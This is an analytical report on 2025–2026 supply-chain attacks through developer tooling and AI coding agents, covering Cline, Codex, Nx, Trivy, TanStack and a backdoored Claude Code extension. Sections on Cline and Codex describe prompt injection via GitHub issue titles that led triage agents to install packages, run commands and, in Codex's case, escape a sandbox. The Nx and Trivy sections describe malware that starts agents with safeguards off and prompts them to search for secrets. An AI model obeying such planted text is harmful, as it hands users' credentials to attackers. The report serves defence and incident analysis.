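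From that account, Wiz sent a pull request to the AWS SDK for JavaScript that fixed a real problem in the library but also added a dependency that extracted the GitHub token during the build. The dependency took the token from a process that AWS's new protection against memory dumps did not cover. With the token, Wiz could become an administrator of the repository. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain this library, and the AWS Console, the website where customers manage their cloud accounts, uses it too. An attacker with the same access could have reached far more people than Amazon Q's users.

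Wiz stopped there and reported the problem on August 25, 2025, one month after AWS had recommended such filters. AWS corrected its filters and revoked the token within 48 hours, then protected the overlooked process in September. Wiz and AWS published the findings on January 15, 2026. After checking its logs, AWS reported that nobody else had exploited the mistake.

AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes the problem to errors in individual projects' settings, not to CodeBuild itself. Wiz agrees that the filters were misconfigured, but points out that CodeBuild still keeps GitHub credentials in the build's memory, where an attacker who bypasses the protections could find them. Wiz therefore puts more trust in preventing untrusted builds from starting. CodeBuild now has a setting that holds a pull request's build until someone approves it in a comment.

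## Cline and Codex, 2026: agents that sort issues as a way into the release job

The Amazon Q attacker had to submit code to get a token out of the build system. Two findings from 2026 suggest that a bug report can be enough if an agent reads it. Both concern projects that used an agent for issue triage (sorting, labelling or answering the bug reports and requests that people post on GitHub). The projects are Cline, an open-source coding agent that developers run in their editor or from the command line, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

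In February 2026, somebody released an unauthorised version of Cline with a publishing token that this weakness had exposed. Security researchers demonstrated parts of a similar attack on Codex and reported it to OpenAI. There is no sign that anyone used it against Codex users.

### From an issue title to a publishing token

This kind of attack requires an agent in the build system that can run commands and reads text that any stranger can post. The agent's job must also be able to write to a cache that another job reads, and that other job must hold the credentials for publishing the product.

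Cline met all four from December 21, 2025, when it added a triage agent to its GitHub workflows, until February 9, 2026. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) worked out how an attacker could get from the triage agent to the release job. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), agrees with his on how the flaw worked.

The agent was Claude Code, which Cline ran through a ready-made workflow step from Anthropic. Cline had changed a setting so that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. Khan wrote a title that made installing a package look like a necessary step before the real work. He tried it in a copy of the repository, using his own API key, and the model installed the package in every attempt. The package's install script ran his code immediately,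 so the model could not inspect it first.

Cline could have let only trusted contributors start the agent, but many bug reports come from strangers, so this would have removed much of the benefit. It also would not have stopped every attack. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University attacked three other agents. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review and Google's Gemini CLI Action both posted secret keys in comments after reading planted instructions. GitHub's Copilot agent started only when a person assigned an issue to it. Guan put the instructions in a part of the issue that the agent reads but people don't see on the page, so the person who assigned it would have had no reason to be suspicious.

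Limiting the agent's tools would have been more reliable. Cline's agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages, although its task was to read and respond to issues. Khan recommended restricting it to reading files and running the few GitHub commands it needed. Rizwan now says the original setup was equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access.

Cline had also limited the job's permissions. Its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but could not change code, and the only other secret the job could reach directly was the key for Anthropic's service. However, any workflow on the main branch could write to the shared cache, even if its file never mentioned caching. The job could therefore change files that a release job would use, though someone who reviewed only these permissions could reasonably have considered the job low-risk.

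An attacker also had to get the genuine cache entries deleted, because GitHub does not allow a job to overwrite an existing entry. GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, so an attacker could fill the cache with junk and then replace the deleted entries with altered files. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* explains that GitHub used to enforce this limit only about once a day. An attacker had to come back and exploit the same flaw several times, at greater risk of being noticed, and on a busy project an ordinary build would probably renew the genuine entries first. On November 20, 2025, a month before Cline added its triage agent, GitHub began enforcing the limit as soon as a cache exceeded it, so a single run of the agent was enough.

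GitHub's June 2026 read-only rule has since made this step much harder, because it should also cover jobs that start when a stranger opens an issue. In September, GitHub added an opt-in setting called `cache-mode`, which lets a project limit the cache access of a single workflow or job. Gooding (2026), in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, links the setting to recent compromises that used cache poisoning.

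Cline could also have broken the connection at the release job, by not using a cache in any job with publishing credentials. Its production release workflow already ran without one. But its nightly workflows, which automatically publish an early version with the latest changes, restored dependencies from the cache to save time. They ran at about 2 a.m. UTC and held tokens for Microsoft's Marketplace, Open VSX and npm.

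These tokens could publish production releases as well as nightly ones. The Marketplace and Open VSX issue tokens to publishers, not for individual extensions, and Cline published both versions of its extension under the same name. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Cline told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval, but that requirement was part of its workflow, and anyone with a stolen token could publish from their own computer without running the workflow. Khan advised Cline to publish nightly versions under a separate name with credentials that worked only there.

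Mistakes this serious may be rare in popular projects. Kaspersky, a security company, scanned more than 130,000 workflows in 30,000 of GitHub's most popular repositories, according to IT-Online's *GitHub Actions workflows house potential security issues* (2026). The scan raised alerts in 90% of the repositories, but Kaspersky found only eight with critical flaws that could lead to a supply-chain compromise. These figures cover workflow mistakes of every kind, whether or not the workflow uses an agent, and they depend on the rules of a scanner that Kaspersky sells.

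### Unanswered reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up with another email, a direct message to Cline's chief executive and a final email on February 7, but got no reply apart from a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

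Somebody else may have found the flaw in the meantime. Aikido, a security company, had already publicly described the same kind of mistake, and Khan had released a tool that automates cache poisoning. Between January 31 and February 3, several of Cline's nightly workflows failed, with a cleanup step ending without any output. Khan recognises this as a sign of his tool malfunctioning. He concluded that somebody had apparently poisoned the cache, but could not tell whether it was another researcher or a criminal, or whether they had got in through the triage agent.

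On February 10, the day after the disclosure, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. He passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones no longer worked.

This was wrong about npm, because the person replacing the npm token had deleted a different one and the exposed token remained active. Cline had checked npm's token management page for organisations, which listed no active tokens, but that page did not show the exposed one. Trying to use the old token would have revealed the mistake. Cline now requires a test of the credential itself whenever it replaces one.

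### Version 2.3.0

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. The unauthorised release remained the latest version for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean one at 11:23 a.m. Cline deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later.

Cline compared the package with the previous version, 2.2.3, and found that the main program file was byte-for-byte identical. The attacker had changed only the package's description file, raising the version number and adding one command that ran after installation. The command installed the newest version of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines and that had become very popular in the preceding months.

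The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads during those eight hours, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The download count doesn't measure how many machines were compromised, because one developer can download a package several times, build machines often download it afresh for every job, and security companies download new releases to inspect them. A machine with install scripts turned off would also have downloaded the package without running the instruction. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the instruction did run on some machines, but that doesn't show how many.

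Even where the instruction ran, the harm was probably small. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, pointed out that OpenClaw, the agent users had not asked for, is not malicious and that the instruction did not start its background service. Rizwan goes further and writes that nobody received malicious code. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, nevertheless classifies the release as malicious code. Both describe the same change and disagree mostly about whether an unauthorised instruction to install a legitimate program counts as malicious. For judging the weakness, it matters more that the attacker could have named any package, including one that steals passwords.

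Nobody has explained why the attacker chose OpenClaw. The choice might have been a prank, a warning or a test of whether the token worked. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker either, and Khan writes only that it was "presumably" someone who had exploited the flaw he reported. The failed nightly runs and the anonymous email support that explanation, but neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies an issue in which an attacker planted instructions for the agent. It is well established that Cline's triage agent could expose the token, but less certain that the attacker obtained it that way.

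The incident did not affect Cline's extension for VS Code or its plugin for JetBrains, another family of code editors. Cline had replaced the tokens for the Marketplace and Open VSX on February 9, and the JetBrains plugin had its own repository and credentials, which the flaw never exposed. This limited the damage considerably, because Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installations and VS Code would have delivered a malicious version of the extension to many users automatically.

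Cline then audited everything it had published since December 21. Its staff unpacked each npm package from the original period of exposure and compared it with the source, file by file. For the extension, they checked that each version matched a tag in the repository and a run of the publishing workflow. The extension check would reveal a version published outside the workflow, as 2.3.0 was, but it could miss the effects of a poisoned cache, because a nightly run that restored altered files would still be a genuine run, started on schedule from the right source. The suspicious runs that Khan found had failed, which makes it less likely that they published anything, but comparing the contents of the nightly extensions would have provided stronger evidence.

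Cline has removed its triage agents and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also publishes to npm with short-lived credentials instead of a stored token. Short-lived credentials would have prevented the delayed use of a stolen token in February, but they don't protect a release job from a poisoned cache. *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how attackers demonstrated this in May 2026 by compromising TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries.

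### Codex

On November 11, 2026, Worty and Madder (2026) of the security company Depi published *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* with OpenAI's permission. The paper describes how an attacker might have taken over a Codex release even though OpenAI already used short-lived credentials to publish Codex on npm. Depi's scanning product had flagged the problem, but some of its customers had taken the alert for a false positive because they could not believe that Codex would be vulnerable.

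The entry point closely resembled Cline's. A workflow in Codex's own public repository used Codex to suggest labels for new issues. It inserted each issue's title and text into the prompt, and a setting allowed any user to start the workflow. The researchers wrote an issue that made Codex run their commands.

Unlike Cline's agent, Codex ran in a sandbox that restricted its access to files, other processes and the network. The researchers escaped it through a debugging interface that was still reachable from inside. They then took two GitHub tokens from the memory of the program that controlled the job. OpenAI had kept these tokens out of the agent's environment, but the controlling program still needed them. The Amazon Q attacker had also taken a token from a build machine's memory. Guan found a similar gap in GitHub's Copilot agent, which removed secrets from the commands it ran but left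 them in the process that started those commands.

The rest of the attack was a plan to reach the publishing job. An attacker could use the stolen tokens to prepare a poisoned cache for a build job with more permissions. Unlike at Cline, that job had no long-lived token to steal, because npm accepted only short-lived credentials from an approved workflow. The last stage therefore relied on a fake Codex release. If a maintainer deleted it, the deletion would start a workflow that could request such a credential and publish a package.

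Worty and Madder write that they gained control of the publishing pipeline of the real package, which developers download millions of times a month. Antipov (2026) reports in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, that their evidence is limited to running commands and extracting tokens in their own test environment. The researchers did not publish a malicious version of Codex, and nobody has found one on npm.

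Antipov also gives two reasons to doubt that the whole sequence would have worked against OpenAI. OpenAI's public workflow ran Codex in a sandbox mode where it could only read files, whereas the researchers tested their escape in a mode that also let it write to the project folder. GitHub's read-only rule may also have prevented the cache poisoning, depending on the workflow's exact permissions. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an issue could make the labelling agent attack the machine it ran on, but weaker evidence that an attacker could have published a release.

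OpenAI corrected the configuration after Depi reported it through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports. The public workflow now sends the issue to a language model with no tools for running commands, which aren't needed to choose a label. A planted instruction can still produce a wrong label, but the model can't act on the build machine. OpenAI initially paid the researchers $1,000, and the final amount was still under review in mid-November. Codex users did not need to install a fix.

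### Why attackers aim for the publishing jobs

In both projects, the triage job held little of lasting value to an attacker. An attacker could have stolen an API key from Cline's agent and run up costs, or posted misleading replies. A job that publishes software is a far more valuable target because its releases go to people who already trust the project.

Nightly jobs are especially attractive to attackers because they run on a schedule, often while nobody is watching, so an attacker who has poisoned the cache only has to wait. Cline required a person to approve its production releases and didn't use the cache in them. Its nightly releases had neither protection, even though their tokens gave access to the same users. Maintainers may understandably see an early test version as less important than a production release, but treating it that way is safe only if the two use separate credentials.

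Testing the product's source code would not have revealed the attack in either case. Cline's repository never contained a malicious change. Version 2.3.0 did not pass through Cline's release pipeline, so none of the project's checks ran on it. The published program would have passed the usual tests anyway, because the program itself had not changed. Comparing the package with the previous one would have exposed the added instruction immediately, as would a trial installation if someone had checked what else was now on the machine. The instruction ran on every installation that allowed install scripts, whereas the payload in event-stream ran only for a particular project and build command.

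The poisoned cache that could expose the token is harder to detect. Cached files are outside the repository, so a reviewer never sees that they have been altered. They take effect only in jobs that restore them, and an attacker can choose entries that a publishing job uses, which can have much the same result as stage-gated behaviour without any code that checks for a release. Pinning would not have exposed the change either. Cline's nightly workflow named each cache entry after a fingerprint of the file that lists its exact dependency versions. A matching name showed that the list was the same, but not that the cached files matched it.

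In the attack that Depi planned against Codex, the build job would have restored the malicious file from the cache and executed it as part of running the project's tests. Those tests could all have passed, since the file was meant to gain access to the release process, not to change how Codex behaved. To notice the file, OpenAI would have needed to check the restored files or record what the test job did besides testing.

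## Nx and Trivy, 2025 and 2026: compromised developer tools that turned to the victim's own agents

The unauthorised version of Cline put a new agent on users' machines. In two other attacks, malicious code looked for coding agents that developers had already installed and gave them written instructions to search for secrets. These attacks compromised Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, in August 2025 and the VS Code extension of Trivy, a security scanner, in February 2026.

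Nx suffered another attack in May 2026, this time through its VS Code extension. The attack began with a hijacked release job at TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and ended with the theft of GitHub's internal code.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx has about 4.6 million weekly downloads, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, an analysis by Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) for the security company Socket. On August 21, 2025, the project added a workflow with an injection flaw. BeyondMachines reports that attackers exploited it with a specially written pull request title and stole the npm publishing token. The attack resembles the one on Cline's triage agent, but it didn't require tricking a model.

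The attackers used the token to publish eight malicious versions of the main package and versions of seven related packages that appear in Upwind's *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c_ Nx Build System Supply-Chain Compromise*. The first malicious version appeared at about 10:32 p.m. UTC on August 26. Kurmi (2025) of StepSecurity found that the malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours.

Each contained a script that npm ran after installation. On macOS and Linux, it looked for SSH keys, npm tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. It also tried to start Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q's command-line agent. Snyk, another security company, explains that the script turned off the agents' safeguards and told them to search the disk for sensitive files.

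The malware created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded what it found to it. CyberInsider reports that GitHub disabled the known repositories at 9 a.m. UTC on August 27, about ten and a half hours after the first malicious release. Until then, anyone who found one could copy its contents. In a second wave, attackers used leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public, according to kfchou in *s1ngularity*.

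Kurmi calls the Nx attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft, while Gooding and colleagues call it one of the first. Less than six weeks earlier, the Amazon Q attacker had tried and failed to start a local agent. The Nx script ran on any macOS or Linux machine that allowed install scripts, so a trial installation could have revealed it.

It is less clear how much the agents contributed. BeyondMachines and CyberInsider both describe agents searching victims' files, so the method apparently worked on some machines. Okta, a login services company, puts the total theft at thousands of developer credentials. But the script could collect many of these without an agent, so the total doesn't show how often a model followed the prompt.

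### The Trivy extension, February 2026

Trivy checks software for known vulnerabilities. Its developer, Aqua Security, also offers it as an extension for VS Code and similar editors. In February 2026, attackers published malicious versions 1.8.12 and 1.8.13 of the extension on Open VSX. According to StepSecurity, as cited in VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*, they had stolen a token that gave them control of Trivy's GitHub repository.

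The added code ran when a developer opened a project folder. According to van der Zee and Burckhardt, in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, it started local coding agents in highly permissive modes and told them to inspect the system. The prompt also instructed the agents to publish the results in a GitHub repository, according to the malware record from GCVE (2026).

GCVE describes what the extension attempted to do, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed theft. The attack could succeed only if the developer had a working agent, the model followed the prompt, and the agent found a GitHub login it could use.

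The malicious code was not in Trivy's public repository. HEAL Security reports that all versions up to 1.8.11 matched the repository, but the two malicious versions had extra code and no tagged release. It concludes that standard review could hardly have detected the tampering. This is true of a review that covers only the source, but comparing the published bundle with the repository would have revealed the added code. A reviewer could also have noticed the missing tags without unpacking the bundle.

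Socket's researchers noticed the suspicious behaviour soon after publication, and Open VSX removed both versions on February 28. GCVE's entry dates from March 26, almost four weeks later, and the description in NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* names only version 1.8.12. A company that searched its machines for that version alone would have missed 1.8.13, in which the attackers refined the malicious behaviour.

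### What a scanner can find in a written payload

A malware scanner can look for exact patterns from known malicious files or for suspicious operations, such as opening a password store and sending its contents to an unfamiliar server. A conventional credential stealer must contain code for these operations, although attackers often scramble it.

Like the Amazon Q attacker, the Trivy attackers could leave that work to an agent on the victim's machine. Two agents may choose different commands for the same request. An attacker can also word the same request in many ways, so a pattern taken from one malicious prompt may not match the next. The upload would go to GitHub, which developers' machines contact all the time.

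Okta quotes a researcher who sees this as a new form of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on the victim's machine. A coding agent is well suited to this because it has a legitimate reason to read files and run commands.

Still, the extension has to start the agent and, if nobody is there to answer permission prompts, turn them off. A scanner can look for code that does both, and a sandbox with an agent installed can record the agent starting. Socket's automated scanner flagged the Nx releases quickly. The attack is also somewhat less reliable than a program that copies a particular file, because the model may refuse or misunderstand its instructions.

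### TanStack, May 2026

The attackers who compromised TanStack delivered ordinary malware through the project's real release pipeline. On May 11, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the attack to a pull request from that morning.

The attacker presented the pull request as a simplification of part of the build. Its malicious commit carried the name "claude" and an invented GitHub address, which could make it look like the work of Anthropic's agent. TanStack's usual test workflow did not run, because it was waiting for a maintainer to approve the new contributor. But a workflow that measured the size of the compiled code used the `pull_request_target` event, which bypasses that approval, so it built the attacker's code automatically.

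The workflow's author had recognised the risk and limited the job to reading the repository but, as at Cline, the job could still write to the shared cache. The malicious code saved a 1.1 GB entry under the name that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker reset the pull request to contain no changes and closed it.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's programs. TanStack published with short-lived credentials, so the programs had no long-lived npm token to steal. Instead, they took a short-lived credential from the memory of the process running the job and used it to publish directly to npm. A second merge a minute after the first produced the second set of malicious versions.

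TanStack's tests failed during both runs, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. The malicious packages reached npm anyway, because any code in that workflow could obtain a publishing credential. A failed test can block a release only if the code under test cannot publish. TanStack could have ensured this by running the tests in a job without permission to request the credential, as long as the publishing job did not restore the same cache.

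TanStack considers itself lucky that the payload broke the tests, since this made the attack easier to notice. It estimates that a more careful attacker could have gone undetected for hours longer. An outside researcher reported the malicious versions after about 20 minutes. TanStack credits a user called carlini in one part of its account and StepSecurity's Ashish Kurmi in another. Kurmi writes in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (2026) that StepSecurity's automated package analysis detected the attack.

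TanStack could not remove most of the versions itself, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on. It marked them as deprecated and asked npm to take them down. It also cleared its caches and rewrote the vulnerable workflow. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks* (2026), the project has since admitted it was careless and is considering restrictions on pull requests. A month later, GitHub introduced its read-only cache rule, which targets this kind of attack.

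### Valid provenance on malicious packages

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports StepSecurity's finding that the malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations. The attestations were valid because the packages came from TanStack's release workflow, running on the main branch. An attestation identifies the pipeline but does not show whether an attacker had taken control of it.

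A developer who checked only the attestation would have had no reason to reject the packages, but their contents were much more suspicious. GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) describes a new 2.3 MB file of scrambled code that was missing from the package's own list of files. The package also had a new dependency that pointed to a commit in a copy of TanStack's repository. GitHub makes commits from such copies available under the original project's address, so the dependency looked official even though the attacker never had write access to the original. Comparing a package with its previous version would have exposed both additions.

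TanStack wants a way to detect packages published from an unexpected step in a workflow. It also says its publishing setup had no review of individual releases. npm's new staged publishing adds that review, but the maintainer who approves a release would still have to inspect the package rather than rely on the attestation.

The payload ran during installation and stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. It also searched npm for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. By the next day it had spread to at least 169 packages on npm and PyPI, the Python registry, according to counts by Aikido and Snyk compiled in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026).

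### From a library to an editor extension

A contributor to Nx installed one of the malicious TanStack packages while working on an unrelated project. Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, explains that the project had a setting to refuse any package version less than seven days old, which should have blocked this one because it had been available for only 77 minutes. But the project also required an older release of pnpm, its package manager, which did not support the setting and ignored it without a warning.

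The malware took the contributor's login token for GitHub's command-line tool, and the attacker was using the token within about a minute. The tool stores this token where any program running as the same user can get it. Nx encouraged contributors to protect the token with a password manager but did not check whether they did.

Over the next few days, the attacker added a workflow meant to steal the organisation's secrets and deleted records of workflow runs. Nx's audit log recorded the suspicious activity, but nobody was watching it. The team knew about the TanStack attack but believed itself safe because its own repositories had not used the infected packages.

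At 12:30 p.m. UTC on May 18, a week after the theft, the attacker published version 18.95.0 of Nx Console, the project's VS Code extension, which had 2.2 million installations. The new version passed the automated checks of Microsoft's Marketplace and Open VSX.

Nx and StepSecurity differ on how the compromised extension was published. Nx's maintainers, quoted in Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026), write that the token let the attacker run workflows as a contributor. Hsu adds that any core contributor could release Nx Console without a second person's approval. StepSecurity's Kurmi (2026), in *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised*, concludes that the attacker built the extension elsewhere and uploaded it with a stolen Marketplace token. Both accounts could be correct if the attacker first used a workflow to extract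 the Marketplace token.

Nx now requires approval before its workflow can publish the extension. As at Cline, such a rule does not stop someone who already holds a leaked publishing token, so Nx also has to keep the token away from unapproved workflows.

In each case, an attacker who had compromised a JavaScript library used one developer's GitHub login to update a VS Code extension. Nx's extension did not use the infected library, so scanning its dependencies would not have revealed the danger.

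### What the extension did and who received it

When a developer opened a project folder, the malicious code started a hidden command disguised as MCP server setup, which many developers who use agents would not have found unusual. The command downloaded the main payload from a commit that the attacker had planted in the official Nx repository. The commit was not on any branch, so a reviewer reading the main branch would not have seen it.

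The attacker had added less than 3 KB of code to the extension. The downloaded payload was much larger and stole credentials for services including GitHub, npm, AWS and the password manager 1Password. It first checked for signs of a small virtual machine of the kind analysts use, and exited if it found any. A sandbox run could therefore have missed the theft even though opening a folder met the first condition.

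This payload collected Claude Code's configuration files along with other secrets but, unlike the Nx malware of 2025, did not use agents to search the disk. Kurmi considers it perhaps one of the first supply-chain payloads designed to collect those configuration files. It also contained code for producing valid provenance attestations. If it found suitable npm credentials, the attacker could use this code to publish more packages that would pass the same check as TanStack's.

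Nx discovered the attack because Microsoft sends publishers an automatic email about every new version. A maintainer who had not expected a release received the email at 12:36 and removed the extension 11 minutes later. The malicious version was on the Marketplace for about 18 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026). On Open VSX, which sends no such email, it stayed up for 36 minutes. Kurmi writes that Open VSX was not affected, but Hsu cites Open VSX's own count of 41 downloads.

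Microsoft counted 28 installations of the malicious version on its Marketplace, whereas Nx recorded about 6,000 activations. One user can activate an extension several times, so there may have been fewer than 6,000 victims. But Microsoft's figure may leave out automatic updates, and Nx's maintainers believe thousands of people were affected.

Raphael Silva of Aikido told The Hacker News that marketplaces impose no waiting period between publication and installation. Even a one-hour delay would have protected Nx Console's users, and a one-day delay would have protected the contributor who installed the TanStack package. These attacks were detected sooner than event-stream and xz, which went unnoticed for more than a month, partly because their payloads behaved so openly. TanStack's malware ran at every installation, and the Nx Console release surprised a maintainer who happened to be reading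 email.

### GitHub's internal code

GitHub detected on May 18 that a malicious VS Code extension had compromised an employee's device. In *Investigating unauthorized access to GitHub-owned repositories*, Wales (2026), GitHub's head of security, confirmed that the attackers had copied internal repositories and called their figure of about 3,800 "directionally consistent" with the investigation. This first statement did not name the extension, but Help Net Security reports that Wales soon identified it as Nx Console. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) also identifies Nx Console, version 18.95.0, as the extension used to gain access.

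GitHub found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer information outside its internal repositories, though some of those repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. It replaced its most important credentials first, on the day it discovered the breach and into the next. Wales's *Investigation update* later covered the replacement of a signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that organisations run themselves. According to the Canadian alert, customers need the new key before they can install future updates.

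GitHub did not explain in its first statement how the attackers got from the employee's device to the repositories. Help Net Security reports that they used stolen credentials to move through build and release systems. This would fit what the payload collected, but it is the least documented step in the attack.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had code stolen through the same TanStack attack, without Nx being involved. It detected malicious activity on May 11 and quickly replaced many of its GitHub tokens, but it missed one, and the attackers used that token to enter the company's repositories. Cline had also left a working credential in place after reacting to a known compromise. Grafana refused to pay a ransom. It says that investigators from the security company Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the code that Grafana delivers to users.

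### TeamPCP

A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the GitHub breach and offered the code for sale. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* gives the price as $95,000. The group specialises in taking over trusted developer tools, stealing credentials from the people who install them, and using those credentials to compromise more tools. Socket estimates that the group has carried out about 20 waves of attacks and tampered with more than 500 tools and packages (Jacobs, 2026, *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale*).

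heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that StepSecurity attributes the attack to TeamPCP and that Socket also suspects the group. It is less certain that the same people carried out every later step. Hsu noticed that whoever held the Nx contributor's token switched to different software on May 15. He considers three explanations: the thief had sold the token, a second person had taken over, or the attackers' automation had changed.

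The Trivy extension is even harder to attribute. iTnews' *GitHub compromised, allegedly by TeamPCP* (2026) lists the Trivy scanner among TeamPCP's targets in early 2026, but van der Zee and Burckhardt connect the February extension to a campaign by an AI-powered bot that attacked open-source projects. Even if TeamPCP attacked the scanner, that would not show that it also wrote the prompts in the extension.

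## The altered Claude Code extension and Plugin4Shell, 2026: when the installed code is not the reviewed code

In October 2026, somebody altered Anthropic's Claude Code extension, apparently through the marketplace that delivers it to users of the Cursor editor and without breaking into Anthropic. The attacker who released a malicious version of Nx Console, by contrast, first had to steal access from its developers. A month before the Claude Code incident, the security company AIR had disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that let four coding agents load code other than the version a marketplace had approved. In both cases, reviewers could have examined the intended code and found nothing wrong with it, while users received different code.

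### The altered extension in Cursor's marketplace

Anthropic's extension lets developers use Claude Code inside their editor. On October 29, 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered an altered build of it from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor said that up to 5,000 users installed the build, but the attacker may have logged in to far fewer machines.

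Early reports differed on where the package had appeared. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* placed it on Open VSX but later added that Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that the Open VSX copy was compromised. Phorion, the Mac security company that found the backdoor, revised its report on October 31. As menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor* explains, the revision corrected the marketplace name and added a second version number. The title of Cursor's notice, reproduced in Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), supports the corrected account by naming Cursor's marketplace and versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313.

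Microsoft analysed the malicious code too and found no sign that its marketplace or npm had distributed it. Phorion's chief executive, Hall (2026), writes in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that version 2.1.313 also disappeared from npm and the VS Code registry. Given Microsoft's finding, this was probably a precaution. Anthropic then published a clean version, 2.1.314, on Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace.

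Anthropic told Microsoft that nobody had breached its systems. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) traces the incident to a compromise of Cursor's marketplace. Cursor's response is consistent with this explanation. It shut the marketplace down, audited access to it, replaced its keys and rebuilt it, and found no other altered extensions. The published accounts do not explain how the attacker got in, or whether they replaced a stored file or uploaded a new version in Anthropic's name.

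### What the altered build did

The attacker inserted 66 lines of code before the legitimate program in the extension's main file, according to OpenSourceMalware researchers quoted by The Hacker News. The rest of the file looked like the normal extension. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the function that normally starts the extension, so users didn't have to click on anything.

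A trial installation would therefore have triggered the code, and an observer could have seen several of its actions. It added the attacker's key to those allowed to log in to the user's account over SSH, the standard system for remote logins. It labelled the key "svc-telemetry" so that it sounded like part of a monitoring service. It then tried to turn on the machine's SSH service and opened an outgoing connection to the attacker's server. The attacker could use this connection to tunnel back to the victim's machine, bypassing firewalls that block only incoming connections.

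The attacker designed the backdoor to outlast the extension. It kept running after the user closed the editor, and retried the connection about once a minute. The attacker also set it to restart after a reboot, using a startup file with an Apple-style name on Macs and a scheduled task called SysMon on Windows. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the backdoor, the startup file or the scheduled task.

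The code also sent the attacker a description of the machine:

- the names of the computer and the user, the operating system and the type of processor
- the home folder and the current working folder
- the email address in the user's Git settings and the machine's public internet address
- the names of up to 40 environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) that looked like credentials

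It did not send those variables' values. Hall points out that the attacker could tell from the names alone which machines held cloud credentials or other tokens, and so which to break into first.

On Macs, a programming mistake often kept the attacker out. The planted key works only if the SSH service, which macOS calls Remote Login, is running. The malware checked the current setting and tried to turn Remote Login on only if the output contained the word "Off". Without administrator rights, the check returns an error message that doesn't contain that word, so the malware didn't try to turn Remote Login on.

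This mistake probably mattered less than it seems. The skipped command could have worked only on a Mac that let the user run administrator commands without a password, and the malware had no way to gain those rights itself. Cursor gives the same reason for believing the attacker could not have logged in to most Macs and Windows machines. Hall found a separate mistake in the Windows code, which passed its setup command to a Unix program that standard Windows lacks.

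Neither mistake protected developers who already had Remote Login turned on, or who turned it on later while the tunnel still worked. The malware also contained setup code for Linux, although Cursor's notice addresses only Windows and macOS users.

Cursor got the company hosting the attacker's server to take it offline, which stopped both the tunnel and the reports. Researchers saw no further malware arrive through the backdoor. Cursor still advises owners of affected machines to isolate them, consider rebuilding them and replace every credential accessible from them, because someone who logged in could have read far more than the first report contained. Phorion suggests searching the SSH logs for logins that used the planted key and appear to come from the machine itself, because connections through the tunnel would appear that way.

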